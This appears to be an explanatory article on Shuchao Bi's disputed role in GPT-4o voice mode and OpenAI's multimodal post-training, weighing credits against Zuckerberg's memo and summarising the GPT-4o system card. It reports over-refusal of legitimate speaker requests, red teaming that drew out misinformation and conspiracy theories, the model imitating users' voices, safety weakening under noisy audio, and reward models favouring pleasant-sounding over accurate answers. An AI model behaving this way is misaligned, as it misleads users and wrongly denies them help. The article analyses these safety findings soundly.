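# Shuchao Bi's work on GPT-4o voice mode and multimodal post-training at OpenAI

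## Who Shuchao Bi is and what multimodal post-training means

Shuchao Bi is an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI until June 2025, when he moved to Meta. When Meta hired him, it called him a co-creator of GPT-4o's voice mode and a former leader of "multimodal post-training" at OpenAI. GPT-4o is OpenAI's 2024 model for text, images and sound. A multimodal model takes in or produces more than one kind of data, such as text, images and audio. Post-training follows a model's first, much larger round of training and shapes how the model behaves.

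### Career

According to the online encyclopedia IQ.wiki, Bi studied mathematics at Zhejiang University in China, then took a master's degree in statistics and a doctorate in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley. It says he worked at Google from 2013, where he built deep learning models for the advertising business, and at YouTube, which Google owns, from 2019. Columbia University's *Distinguished Lecture* (2025), the notice for a talk he gave that June, puts his time at Google at 11 years. He co-founded YouTube Shorts, the company's short-video product, and led its algorithm organisation, which was responsible for the systems that rank and recommend clips. The Org's *Shuchao Bi*, an undated career profile, lists him as a director of engineering at YouTube who led the Shorts Discovery team.

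When he joined OpenAI matters to any judgement of his part in GPT-4o, which the company announced on 13 May 2024. IQ.wiki puts his arrival in that same month. It is a shaky authority on dates, since it also places the launch of Meta's new AI lab in June 2024, a year too early, and no better public source for the month has turned up. The year is safer: 11 years at Google, counted from 2013, run to 2024. (The 2013 comes from IQ.wiki too, so this is a check on consistency more than a second witness.)

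The end of his time at OpenAI is much clearer. Columbia Engineering's *Exploring the Past — and Future — of AI* records that he was still lecturing as an OpenAI researcher on 12 June 2025. *Meta taps four OpenAI researchers for Superintelligence team* (Gurman and Wagner, 2025) reported that Meta signed him on Friday 27 June, along with his colleagues Jiahui Yu, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren. The following Monday, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, named him among eleven new hires in a staff memo announcing Meta Superintelligence Labs. Fortune's *Key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's memo on Meta's new superintelligence AI effort* (2025) includes the full text. If the May 2024 date is right, Bi spent about thirteen months at OpenAI.

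Public reports don't establish whether Bi was still at Meta in late 2026. In August 2026, the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (智东西) reported in *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* that Yu was leaving to found a company. It said that seven of the memo's eleven hires were Chinese researchers and that two of them, Yu and Ruoming Pang, had left. It did not name Bi, but this is weak evidence that he stayed. Pang was never on the memo's list, so the outlet had probably not checked the list name by name.

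### Pre-training and post-training

Developers build a large language model in two broad phases. In the first, pre-training, they train a neural network on an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token a little more probable. The resulting model has learned a great deal about language and the world, but it only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce more questions in the style of an exam paper, because questions often follow questions in its training data.

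Post-training turns this into something people can use. OpenAI described an influential three-stage version of the process in its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The stages are supervised fine-tuning, training a reward model, and reinforcement learning.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example answers that people judge to be good. Human writers take prompts like those users send and write the replies they would like to see. The model still learns by predicting the next token, now on a small, carefully chosen set of texts. This is enough to make it answer questions instead of extending them. But good examples are slow and expensive to write, and a model that only imitates them gets no direct signal about which of two plausible answers is better. People can often judge that much more quickly than they can write an ideal answer.

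The reward model puts those judgements to use. Developers show people two or more answers to the same prompt and ask which they prefer, then train a separate model to give each answer a single number, its score, in such a way that the scores account for the choices. The link between scores and choices is a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. If answer A has score rA and answer B has score rB, then

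P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that people would choose A roughly 73% of the time. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 0.73. Equal scores give exactly 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95.

Training starts from the raters' recorded choices and adjusts the reward model's scores to make those choices more probable. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the rater chose A, as predicted, the penalty in this example is about 0.31 and the scores shift slightly. If the rater chose B, to which the model had given only a 27% probability, the penalty is about 1.31 and the scores shift more. Over many thousands of comparisons, the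 scores come to reflect what the raters tend to like, but only for those raters and the sort of answers they saw.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model again. The model writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Nobody has to supply a correct answer, since the model learns from its own attempts. This approach is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, although the human feedback reaches the model indirectly, through the reward model.

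Developers usually limit how far this last stage can move the model from its starting point, normally the fine-tuned model. They do this because the reward model was trained on a limited number of comparisons, mostly between answers like those the starting model gives. It scores such answers fairly well, but it has to extrapolate for very different ones and will score some of them far too high. Reinforcement learning searches for high scores, so with enough freedom it will find these overrated answers. For instance, if raters mildly preferred longer answers, an unrestrained model could end up padding everything it wrote. A model that drifts too far can also lose fluency and variety it had before.

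The common restraint is a charge subtracted from the score:

adjusted score = r − β × ln(p_new / p_start)

Here p_new is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, p_start is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β sets the strength of the restraint. (Averaged over the new model's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) Suppose β = 0.1 and the two answers score 2 and 1, as before. If training has made the better answer 20 times as probable as it was at the start, ln 20 is about 3, so the penalty is 0.3 and the answer is still 0.7 ahead of the other, assuming the other's probability has not changed. If training has made it a million times as probable, the penalty is about 1.4, which is more than its 1-point advantage. The rule therefore allows modest improvements with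 little penalty, but a wholesale change of behaviour is worthwhile only if it greatly increases the reward.

This is the general method, which researchers developed on text. OpenAI's GPT‑4o announcement, *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), mentions "refining the model's behavior through post-training" but does not list the stages.

### What changes when the answer is sound

Before GPT-4o, ChatGPT's Voice Mode used a chain of three separate models. The first transcribed the user's speech, the second, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, wrote a reply, and the third converted the reply into audio. Responses took 2.8 seconds on average with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. OpenAI reports that GPT-4o responds to audio in 320 milliseconds on average and 232 at best, which it compares to human response time in conversation.

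That is about 17 times as fast as the GPT-4 chain. The single network probably does not account for all of the speedup. Using GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 in the old chain saved 2.6 seconds, so a good part of the wait came from the text model and not from the handovers between models. GPT-4o also handles plain text twice as fast as its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, in OpenAI's service for developers.

Besides being slow, the chain lost information. If a user said "I'm fine" in a shaking voice, GPT-4 received only the words. According to OpenAI, the text model could not observe tone, multiple speakers or background noise, among other limitations, and it could not produce laughter, singing or expressions of emotion.

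GPT-4o is a speech-to-speech model. It takes in audio and produces audio itself, without separate transcription and text-to-speech steps. OpenAI trained it as one network, end to end across text, vision and audio. When separate models handled these steps, post-training GPT-4 could change the wording of a reply but not its sound, which came from the text-to-speech model. In a speech-to-speech model, the same network produces the words and the voice, so training on listeners' preferences about delivery can change the weights that also determine the words.

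The following points about the training stages apply to speech-to-speech models in general and are not a description of OpenAI's procedure. In supervised fine-tuning, each example answer is now a recording, so the model learns to reproduce the speaker's pace, accent and mood along with the content, whether or not anybody intended this. Someone has to decide what a good reading of a recipe sounds like, and how it should differ from a good reply to bad news.

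Comparisons also get harder. Two clips may contain the same words and differ only in tone, so raters have to listen to both, which takes a minute for two 30-second answers. More often the clips will differ in both wording and delivery. A score gap of 1 still means that listeners would pick the higher-scoring clip about 73% of the time, but developers can't tell from the gap whether listeners picked it for being correct or for sounding warm. A reward model trained on such choices can end up giving higher scores to answers that sound pleasant but are less accurate. Developers could ask for separate ratings of content and delivery, but they would then have to decide how much each should count.

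The restraint on reinforcement learning matters for voice for the same reason it matters for text. If listeners slightly prefer a lively voice, an unrestrained model could become steadily livelier until it sounded exuberant even when answering a grieving user.

Speaker identity is a problem with no real counterpart in text. A network that can generate speech can in principle produce many voices, and its developer needs it to keep the same one for a whole conversation. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o, it said that audio output would at first use only a selection of preset voices.

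A voice system also has to judge when the user has finished speaking, because speech has no equivalent of pressing a key to send a message. Half a second of silence may mean that the user has finished or is looking for a word. A system that replies too early cuts people off, and one that waits to be sure loses some of the speed that made it feel like conversation. *OpenAI releases GPT-4o, natively interfacing with text, voice*, a forum post about the release, noted that users could now interrupt the model mid-sentence. To support this, developers can train the model on conversations in which people interrupt each other, use ordinary software that stops playback when the microphone picks up speech, or do both. The announcement does not explain which OpenAI chose. After an interruption, a sensible next reply also depends on how much of the last one the user heard.

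### From announcement to release

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and began releasing its text and image input and text output to ChatGPT users that day, but not its new voice mode. The company said it would spend the coming weeks and months on the infrastructure, "usability via post-training" and safety work needed to release the other kinds of input and output. It promised subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid tier, an early test version of the new voice mode "in the coming weeks".

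The alpha test of what OpenAI came to call Advanced Voice Mode began on 30 July 2024, eleven weeks after the announcement, with a small group of Plus subscribers. On 24 September, OpenAI began a wider release to subscribers of Plus and the Team plan for businesses.

If Bi joined OpenAI in May 2024, he came too late for most of the training behind GPT-4o, which OpenAI showed on 13 May, but in time for the post-training that its voice mode still needed before public release. If he started even a few months earlier, it is much more plausible that he worked on the original model.

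## What the published credits show about Bi's role

In a memo of 30 June 2025, which Fortune printed in full, Mark Zuckerberg described each new hire in a line or two. He wrote that Bi co-created GPT-4o voice mode and o4-mini, and led multimodal post-training at OpenAI. (o4-mini is a small reasoning model, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering.) Zuckerberg gave no dates or details, and he had reason to be flattering because he was introducing expensive recruits to his own staff.

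OpenAI's contributor lists are the best public way to check the memo. In them, the company credits people for their work on a model and sometimes gives their roles. Seven of these lists, from GPT-4o in 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, are relevant to Bi's role.

### What "co-creator" and "led" could mean

"Co-creator" could mean someone who had the original idea, someone who ran an essential part of the work, or any of the hundreds of people who contribute to a large model. Zuckerberg seems to have used the word loosely, and not only for the main people behind a product. He called Huiwen Chang a co-creator of GPT-4o's image generation, but wrote only that Ji Lin "helped build" it. OpenAI's credits for the image generator list both as "research contributors", below the foundational and core researchers.

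"Led" is ambiguous too. The credits in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a report on the model's safety testing, limits and safeguards, list several kinds of leader for the multimodal work alone. Mark Chen led the multimodal organisation, Prafulla Dhariwal was the multimodal lead, Christine McLeavey was the audio manager and Mianna Chen was the programme lead. Other people led particular technical jobs. Someone can manage researchers without leading the technical work on any one model, or lead that work without managing anyone. Zuckerberg could have meant either, and he didn't say when Bi held the position.

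### GPT-4o voice mode

OpenAI does not name Bi anywhere in the system card, which it published on 8 August 2024, nine days after the alpha test of Advanced Voice Mode began. It credits other people with leading the work he is said to have done. Alexander Kirillov was the "Post-Training Multimodal lead", almost exactly the role that Zuckerberg attributed to Bi. Kirillov also led audio post-training with James Betker and Yu Zhang. Betker and Alexis Conneau led audio pre-training, and Conneau, Zhang and Tao Xu led the work on interruptions. Kirillov writes on his website that he joined OpenAI to lead its multimodal research group, which fits the credits.

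Bi may have joined too late to be on the list, OpenAI may have left him off it, or Zuckerberg may have exaggerated. More than one of these could be true.

The list appears to mostly record work done before GPT-4o's announcement in May 2024. OpenAI credits people for writing the launch blog post and producing the launch demos, and it counts Andrej Karpathy among the core contributors, although he had left the company that February. If Bi arrived in May, any work he did on the voice came too late for such a list. The model was still changing then, as OpenAI gave outside testers versions "at different stages of training" until late June.

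Somebody at OpenAI edited the credits before August, because they include a section for people who worked on the system card itself. This counts against the explanation above, since that person could have added new audio team members at the same time. But it would have been natural to add only the new section.

Yi Shen's case also suggests that OpenAI didn't update the audio credits. Shen, who has since moved to Google DeepMind, writes on his website that he "led or co-led" the research on Advanced Voice Mode at OpenAI, trained ChatGPT's speech-to-speech models and took their daily users from zero into the millions. He isn't in the GPT-4o credits either. If his account is right, the credits omit at least one person who was central to releasing voice mode, and Bi's absence is much weaker evidence against his role. However, this is Shen's own description of his work, and he gives no starting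 date and doesn't mention Bi.

A simple mistake is harder to believe. OpenAI's lists do contain errors, such as naming Ally Bennett twice for o3 and o4-mini and putting Edmund Wong in two different tiers for GPT-4.1. In the system card, OpenAI also thanks every employee "not explicitly mentioned", but this is a courtesy, and the text then mentions recruiters, lawyers and executive assistants. The GPT-4o credits list hundreds of people, including some who worked on pricing and marketing. OpenAI might well have forgotten someone with a small part in the audio work, but it is unlikely to have forgotten one of the main people unless that person arrived after it had drawn up the list.

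The remaining explanation is that Zuckerberg exaggerated Bi's connection with voice mode. He could easily have done so, but he probably didn't invent the connection, since his other claims about who worked on which OpenAI model hold up well (see the table below). Most likely, Bi arrived around the time of the announcement and worked on voice mode before its release or on later versions of it, and Zuckerberg called this co-creation.

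A reliable starting date for Bi would help most, short of separate credits for Advanced Voice Mode, which OpenAI doesn't appear to have published. If he joined in, say, January 2024, a late arrival would no longer explain his absence from the credits, which would mean either that OpenAI left him out or that the memo overstated his role. Shen's starting date would show whether OpenAI left out people who were already working on voice before May. Even a firm date wouldn't settle how much Bi did, which someone who worked with him would have to describe, ideally Kirillov, Betker, Zhang or Shen.

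### o4-mini and the other models

The claim about o4-mini has better support. OpenAI (2025) names Bi among the contributors to o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models that it released together on 16 April 2025. This confirms some involvement but little else, because the list gives nearly 400 names in alphabetical order, with no roles. Being listed doesn't show that a person did research, since the list includes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Niko Felix, whom the company had credited with communications and marketing for GPT-4o.

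OpenAI's list also covers o3 and o4-mini together. Zuckerberg credited Bi with o4-mini but not o3, while he credited Hongyu Ren and Jiahui Yu with both. Perhaps he knew of a real division of labour, but the list isn't enough to confirm it.

Bi seems to have joined the work on this line of models late. OpenAI's contributions page for o1, its first reasoning model, does not list him. It does list four of the people Meta hired with him. Ren, Shengjia Zhao and Trapit Bansal appear as "foundational contributors", the top research tier, and Yu appears as a contributor.

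Seven of Zuckerberg's eleven hires came from OpenAI. The next table shows how OpenAI credited each of them on all seven lists, in order of release. "Listed" means the list gives no roles, and a dash means the name is missing.

| | GPT-4o | o1 | GPT-4.5 | 4o image generation | GPT-4.1 | o3 and o4-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuchao Bi | – | – | – | special thanks | contributor | listed | – |
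| Trapit Bansal | – | foundational | – | – | – | listed | – |
| Huiwen Chang | core | – | contributor | contributor | – | – | – |
| Ji Lin | core | – | contributor | contributor | core | listed | listed |
| Hongyu Ren | core | foundational | – | – | core | listed | – |
| Jiahui Yu | lead, visual perception | contributor | contributor | special thanks | research lead | listed | – |
| Shengjia Zhao | core | foundational | core | – | core | listed | listed |

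Whenever one of these lists covers a model that Zuckerberg mentions, it includes the hire's name, except for Bi and GPT-4o. He didn't match people to models at random, which is a reason to think the voice claim has some basis. It is still the memo's least supported claim linking a hire to a model.

Bi's three appearances in the credits fall within about three weeks in the spring of 2025. The earliest is in the late March credits for 4o image generation, where OpenAI lists him only under "Special Thanks". The 24 people in that group include Altman, company president Greg Brockman, several other executives and some researchers. Bi's listing may reflect seniority or help from a neighbouring team, but it doesn't show that he helped build the image generator.

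OpenAI's April 2025 announcement, *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, contains the only list that gives Bi a research role. He is one of 39 "research contributors", below four research leads and 39 core contributors. Yu is one of the leads, and Ren, Zhao and Lin are core contributors. By this measure, Bi had a smaller part in GPT-4.1 than any of these four colleagues.

Bi's absence from the two 2025 lists is weaker evidence about his role. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) announced a large general model in February and noted that it did not support Voice Mode, video or screen sharing in ChatGPT, so a multimodal specialist might have had little to do on it. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, about six weeks after Meta signed Bi. Of the seven people in the table, only Zhao and Lin are among the contributors in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025). Ren, Yu, Bansal and Chang are missing too,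 so Bi's absence is no evidence that he in particular did little in his last months at OpenAI.

### Leading multimodal post-training

None of the seven lists gives Bi a leading role. That doesn't necessarily contradict Zuckerberg's memo, because the credits record who did what on a particular model, and a person can run a team without getting a title in them. Zuckerberg wrote that four of the hires had led work at OpenAI: Bi multimodal post-training, Ren a group for post-training, Yu the perception team and Zhao synthetic data. OpenAI's credits contain a matching title only for Yu, who was one of the visual perception leads for GPT-4o. Ren and Zhao appear high on several lists but never as leads.

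Press coverage has the same gap. Reporting the move for Bloomberg, Gurman and Wagner wrote that Yu had led the Perception team, but described Bi, Zhao and Ren only as "notable researchers". They didn't name a team for Zhao or Ren either, so the omission of Bi's is weak evidence against him. None of the researchers responded to requests for comment, Meta declined, and OpenAI had not replied when the story ran. Neither Bi nor OpenAI appears to have confirmed or disputed Zuckerberg's description since.

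Bi probably supplied the speaker's note for his June 2025 lecture at Columbia University himself, as speakers usually do. It describes him as a researcher at OpenAI "with a focus on multimodal and reinforcement learning". That focus fits the memo, but the only leading role in the note is his earlier one at YouTube Shorts. Columbia Engineering's account of the lecture likewise describes him as an engineering director at Google and a researcher at OpenAI. If he was running multimodal post-training that month, it is a little odd that neither text mentions it. However, OpenAI researchers often don't have senior titles, and the company may not have wanted to publicize its internal structure.

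Bi's profile on The Org offers some support for the memo. It lists his title at OpenAI as "Research Scientist Manager", which implies that he had people reporting to him, but it doesn't identify the team he managed or the dates.

The memo conflicts with Kirillov's credit only if it means that Bi held the position at the same time as Kirillov. OpenAI names Kirillov in the GPT-4o credits but on none of the other six lists, so he may have moved on after GPT-4o, and Bi may have taken over some or all of his work. This would reconcile the memo with the credits, but it is an inference from Kirillov's absence from those lists, and no public source says it happened.

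The credits for 4o image generation only thank Bi, though one might expect them to give him a larger role if he had taken over multimodal post-training by the spring of 2025. OpenAI's *推出 4o 图像生成* (2025), the Chinese version of the announcement, attributes the model's visual fluency partly to intensive post-training, which is multimodal post-training by any ordinary definition. Bi's team may have worked on how models understand images and sound and left image generation to others. In that case, "multimodal post-training" would be too broad a name for what he led. All of the public evidence would fit a claim that he managed a group working on part of it.

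| Claim | Source | What OpenAI's credits confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Bi co-created GPT-4o voice mode | Zuckerberg's memo | Nothing. He is not in the GPT-4o credits |
| Bi co-created o4-mini | Zuckerberg's memo | He contributed to o3, o4-mini or both, in an unstated role |
| Bi led multimodal post-training | Zuckerberg's memo | Nothing. Kirillov was the lead for GPT-4o |
| Shen led or co-led research on Advanced Voice Mode | Shen's website | Nothing. He is not in the GPT-4o credits |

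## How GPT-4o's voice was post-trained

OpenAI's fullest public account of how it trained GPT-4o's voice is its August 2024 system card. It covers the work of a large team, and no public source attributes any part of that work to Bi.

Because the card is a safety report, it is fairly detailed on the behaviour OpenAI wanted to prevent, but it has almost nothing on how the voice came to sound lively, which is what most people noticed about the voice.

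Between early March and late June 2024, more than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages in all, tried to make successive versions of GPT-4o misbehave, a practice known as red teaming. The first ten could only have one-message exchanges with an early version. In the last phase, 65 testers had real-time conversations with the model in the iPhone app. OpenAI turned the testers' findings into measurable tests and sometimes used them to generate synthetic training data to correct a particular fault.

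OpenAI controlled GPT-4o's voice by training some behaviour into the model and by adding classifiers and filters, separate programs that check the model's inputs or outputs and can block them. Trained behaviour can extend to requests that nobody anticipated, but it sometimes fails. A classifier can be more dependable at the one thing it checks, but it can't replace a blocked answer with a better one.

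| Problem | Trained into the model | Placed around the model |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking in the wrong voice | Example answers in the preset voice | Classifier that stops any other voice |
| Identifying people by voice | Refusals, except for famous quotations | None described |
| Guessing a speaker's traits | Refusals or hedged answers | None described |
| Treating accents unequally | Varied user voices in the training data | None described |
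| Harmful requests | Refusals learned in text | Moderation of transcripts of both sides |
| Erotic or violent speech | None described | Moderation of a transcript of the request |
| Copyrighted material and music | Refusals | Text and music filters, plus an instruction not to sing during the alpha test |

### Keeping to one voice

OpenAI created the preset voices with voice actors. In all of the post-training audio, the example answer used the voice from a sample in the system message, which contains the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation. This supervised fine-tuning probably teaches the model to copy whatever voice is in the sample, which would explain how one model could offer several voices.

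The same habit may have contributed to another problem described in the card. In rare cases during testing, the model began to imitate the user's voice. OpenAI published a recording in which it bursts out with "No!" and then continues in a voice similar to the tester's. The company linked some of these cases to very short, often inaudible messages, produced when users coughed or talked to the model in a noisy place such as a car. It doesn't explain why these would cause imitation. One plausible reason is that a pre-trained network continues whatever it receives, and if a user's turn breaks off after a fraction of a second, the most likely continuation is more of the user's voice. Post-training made this rare but didn't eliminate it.

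This is why OpenAI added the classifier. It checks the voice while the model is generating audio and cuts off the output if the speaker doesn't match the chosen preset. In English, OpenAI reports a precision of 0.96, meaning that about 96 of every 100 blocked outputs were in the wrong voice, and a recall of 1.0, meaning that the classifier caught all the wrong-voice outputs. For other languages, it reports a precision of 0.95 and the same recall.

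The precision figure is hard to interpret because it depends on how common wrong voices were in the test, and OpenAI doesn't give that number. Suppose the test contained 1,000 conversations with a wrong voice and 1,000 without. A classifier that caught all of the first group with a precision of 0.96 would also have stopped about 42 of the second. If only one in 1,000 real conversations had a wrong voice, the same classifier would stop that one and about 42 good ones, a precision of roughly 2%. If wrong voices made up a smaller share of the test, the real precision could be much higher.

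Recall doesn't have this problem, although it still depends on which wrong voices OpenAI tested. These voices included other presets, clips of the model copying a voice from the prompt, and various human samples. OpenAI claims to catch every "meaningful" deviation but doesn't define "meaningful".

OpenAI admits that it disconnected more conversations than necessary when people spoke languages other than English. Its non-English score covers roughly the 20 most widely spoken languages, so speakers of less common languages may have had more trouble. The trade was still sensible, because a model that can speak in other people's voices is useful for fraud, which is worse than an annoying dropped call.

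### What the model may infer from a voice

A model that takes in audio directly might recognise people by their voices, which would help anyone trying to identify a stranger from a recording. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify speakers by voice, but still to identify famous quotations from their words. The model should name Abraham Lincoln if an unknown person recites "four score and seven years ago", but refuse to identify a celebrity who reads out a random sentence.

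OpenAI found that correct refusals rose from 0.83 in an early version to 0.98 in the released model, and correct compliance rose from 0.70 to 0.83. Training a model to refuse more often tends to make it refuse harmless requests too, so the improvement on both measures suggests that it learned, at least partly, to tell which requests to refuse. The released model still refused about one in six legitimate requests, but answered only one in 50 of those it should have refused.

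OpenAI divides guesses about a speaker's characteristics into two kinds. "Ungrounded inference" covers traits that nobody could determine from the audio alone, such as intelligence, occupation, religion or criminal history. "Sensitive trait attribution" covers traits that the audio could plausibly indicate, such as accent or nationality. The line is debatable, since many people have the accent of a country they are not citizens of. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for ungrounded inferences and to hedge on sensitive traits, for example by answering that a speaker sounds as if they have a British accent.

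Accuracy on these requests rose from 0.60 to 0.84, so the model still got 16 in 100 wrong. OpenAI gives one figure for both kinds of request, so the errors may include both guesses about somebody's religion and refusals to discuss an accent, which are a much smaller fault.

### Accents

OpenAI also post-trained GPT-4o on a varied set of input voices so it would work equally well for different users. To check this, the company collected 27 English voice samples from male and female speakers from a wide range of countries. It then used Voice Engine, its text-to-speech system, to turn test questions into speech in those voices and in three of OpenAI's preset voices.

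The questions came from four standard tests of knowledge, common sense and text completion. GPT-4o did slightly worse with the 27 collected voices, but the difference was not significant, and OpenAI found no variation in what the model refused.

This is good evidence that the model could handle accents as Voice Engine reproduces them. It is weaker evidence about real conversation, because every test voice spoke English and a synthetic voice reading an exam question doesn't hesitate, mumble or restart sentences.

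### Harmful requests and the trouble with synthetic speech

OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o to refuse harmful requests in text, and found that these refusals mostly carried over to speech. This is a major benefit of using a single network, because developers don't have to teach every refusal again with recordings.

The published scores conflict, however. In the main text of the card's PDF, OpenAI rates 95% of text answers and 93% of audio answers as safe. The web version's figures are 99% and 100%, which match those in the appendix to both versions. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, and the lower pair may be left over from an earlier test. Audio is within two percentage points of text in both pairs, so the conclusion about carry-over holds. But the share of unsafe spoken answers could be anywhere from almost zero to 7%.

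To get these scores, OpenAI converted written prompts from its existing safety tests to audio with text-to-speech, played them to GPT-4o and scored transcripts of the spoken answers. This let OpenAI reuse large collections of tests without recording anybody. It left out or rewrote prompts that are awkward to read aloud, such as equations, on the reasonable assumption that few people would say them to a voice assistant.

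OpenAI acknowledges that synthetic prompts may miss background noise, people talking over each other, and differences in intonation and emotional tone. Scoring a transcript would also miss a menacing delivery if the words were harmless. The voice-matching test was an exception because OpenAI had to examine the audio itself.

OpenAI saw anecdotal evidence that the model's safety behaviour weakened when the audio was poor, noisy or full of echoes, and when something interrupted the model as it spoke. These conditions are common in phone calls, but the synthetic tests mostly left them out, so the published scores probably make the model look safer than it is.

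### Other weaknesses OpenAI admitted

Testers got the model to repeat false information aloud and to produce conspiracy theories, and some worried that an emotive voice would make these more convincing than text. OpenAI measured persuasion with more than 3,800 participants in US states without close Senate races. Audio clips from GPT-4o shifted political opinions 78% as much as clips from humans, and conversations with it shifted them 65% as much as conversations with people. A week later, the effects of both were within one percentage point of zero. This counts against the idea that the voice was unusually persuasive, though the study covered party preferences, not conspiracy theories.

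The model sometimes spoke foreign languages with a non-native accent. The filter for erotic and violent speech checked words, and OpenAI had not designed it to catch moans, screams or gunshots. However, OpenAI reports some evidence that the model tended to refuse to produce sound effects in general.

OpenAI also noticed early users talking to the model as if they had bonded with it. One told it, "This is our last day together." OpenAI considered these cases benign but wanted to study what happens over longer periods. It also said that letting people interrupt the model whenever they like could affect how they behave with each other. It described no training or filter to prevent attachment.

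### What the card leaves out

The card confirms only one of the three usual stages of post-training for audio, supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI writes that it aligns its models to human preferences during post-training, which suggests a reward model, but it doesn't describe one. It is unclear whether people chose between pairs of spoken answers or compared only text.

An outside team could copy the safeguards from the card's description, but not the voice. The card doesn't name a reinforcement learning algorithm, give the amount of audio data, or explain how OpenAI trained the model to handle interruptions, even though the credits name leads for that work.

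### A fuller recipe from another team

Alibaba's Qwen team has published much more about a comparable model. Its *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes the post-training of a model that takes in text, images, audio and video and replies in text or speech. OpenAI's method may have differed at every step.

Qwen3-Omni has two main parts. The Thinker writes the reply as text, and the Talker turns it into speech as it arrives. The Qwen team post-trained each part separately.

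The Thinker went through three stages. The first was a light round of supervised fine-tuning on conversations in text, images, audio and mixtures of these. The second was distillation from stronger Qwen models. The Thinker first learned to reproduce their answers, then wrote its own while training moved its probabilities for each token closer to a stronger model's. The last stage was reinforcement learning. Fixed rules set the reward for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and another language model judged the answers to open-ended tasks.

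The Talker went through four:

1. The team trained it on hundreds of millions of speech examples, so that it learned to turn the content of a reply into sound. (This is post-training by the team's own label, though the scale is closer to pre-training.)
2. It continued with cleaner data, because noise in the first set had led the Talker to produce speech that didn't match the reply. It also added longer inputs.
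3. It built pairs of better and worse speech samples in many languages and used direct preference optimization, a method that makes the better sample more probable and the worse one less so without a separate reward model.
4. It fine-tuned the Talker on particular speakers, to give it specific voices and make it sound more natural and expressive.

The fourth step has the same purpose as OpenAI's example answers in preset voices, but OpenAI applied its rule to all of the post-training audio. The GPT-4o card does not describe steps like the third. Splitting the model also makes it easier to treat correctness and pleasant delivery separately, because the team can reward the Thinker for what it writes and the Talker for how it sounds.

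### What has replaced it

OpenAI has since replaced most of this system with models released about a year after Bi left. It released GPT-Realtime-2 to developers on 7 May, according to its *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026). The model can reason before answering, at one of five effort levels set by the developer, and can fill the wait with phrases such as "let me check that". On Big Bench Audio, a test of reasoning with audio input, it scored 15.2% higher than GPT-Realtime-1.5. OpenAI has since updated it to GPT-Realtime-2.1, which it describes in *New Realtime models on the API* as better at handling silence, noise and interruptions.

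OpenAI launched GPT-Live in ChatGPT on 8 July. The software developer Simon Willison noted in *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026) that the app's voice mode had until then run on a model from the GPT-4o era. Subscribers still need the older mode to share video or their screens, according to OpenAI's undated help page *ChatGPT Voice*. On 10 September, OpenAI announced in *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT-Live-1 in the API* (2026) that developers could also use GPT-Live in their own products.

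GPT-Live can receive and produce speech at the same time, which Advanced Voice Mode could not do. Advanced Voice Mode relied on a turn detector, a small separate model that predicted when the user had finished speaking. Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that the main model could start work only after the detector had made this prediction. GPT-Live doesn't need a turn detector for conversation. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026), the voice model itself determines many times per second whether to speak, wait or interrupt. OpenAI has therefore moved the timing of replies into the voice model, where training can shape it.

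For web searches and harder questions, GPT-Live passes the task to another model and keeps talking until the result arrives. At launch the other model was GPT-5.5, and since September it can be GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*. As in the three-model chain that GPT-4o replaced, a separate model does the difficult reasoning, but the voice model still receives the user's audio directly. OpenAI can also switch to a better reasoning model without retraining the voice model.

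OpenAI has published even less about how it trained GPT-Live than about how it trained GPT-4o, but it has improved the tests. The tests in its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) used synthetic speech and recordings from users who had agreed to share them. On the user recordings, Advanced Voice Mode scored 0.74 for handling requests about illicit behaviour, and GPT-Live-1, the version for paying users, scored 0.97. On self-harm, they scored 0.89 and 0.96.

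These gains are partly a product of the test, because OpenAI built it around cases that Advanced Voice Mode had not handled well, and almost any new model would do better on them. That makes the emotional reliance result more worrying, since GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 against the older system's 0.88. The drop was not statistically significant, and the new model did much better on synthetic prompts, scoring 0.91 against 0.72. Still, two years after OpenAI first noticed users becoming attached to the voice, its tests on real conversations showed no clear progress on the problem.

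## Reinforcement learning in o3 and o4-mini, and in Bi's lecture

OpenAI has never explained what part reinforcement learning played in training GPT-4o's voice. It has been a little more open about o3 and o4-mini, the reasoning models it released in April 2025, and it lists Bi as a contributor to them. Two months later, in a lecture at Columbia University, Bi said reinforcement learning was part of what AI still needed.

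### More reinforcement learning, and tools

A reasoning model writes a long series of intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Reinforcement learning makes the chains that earn a high reward more likely.

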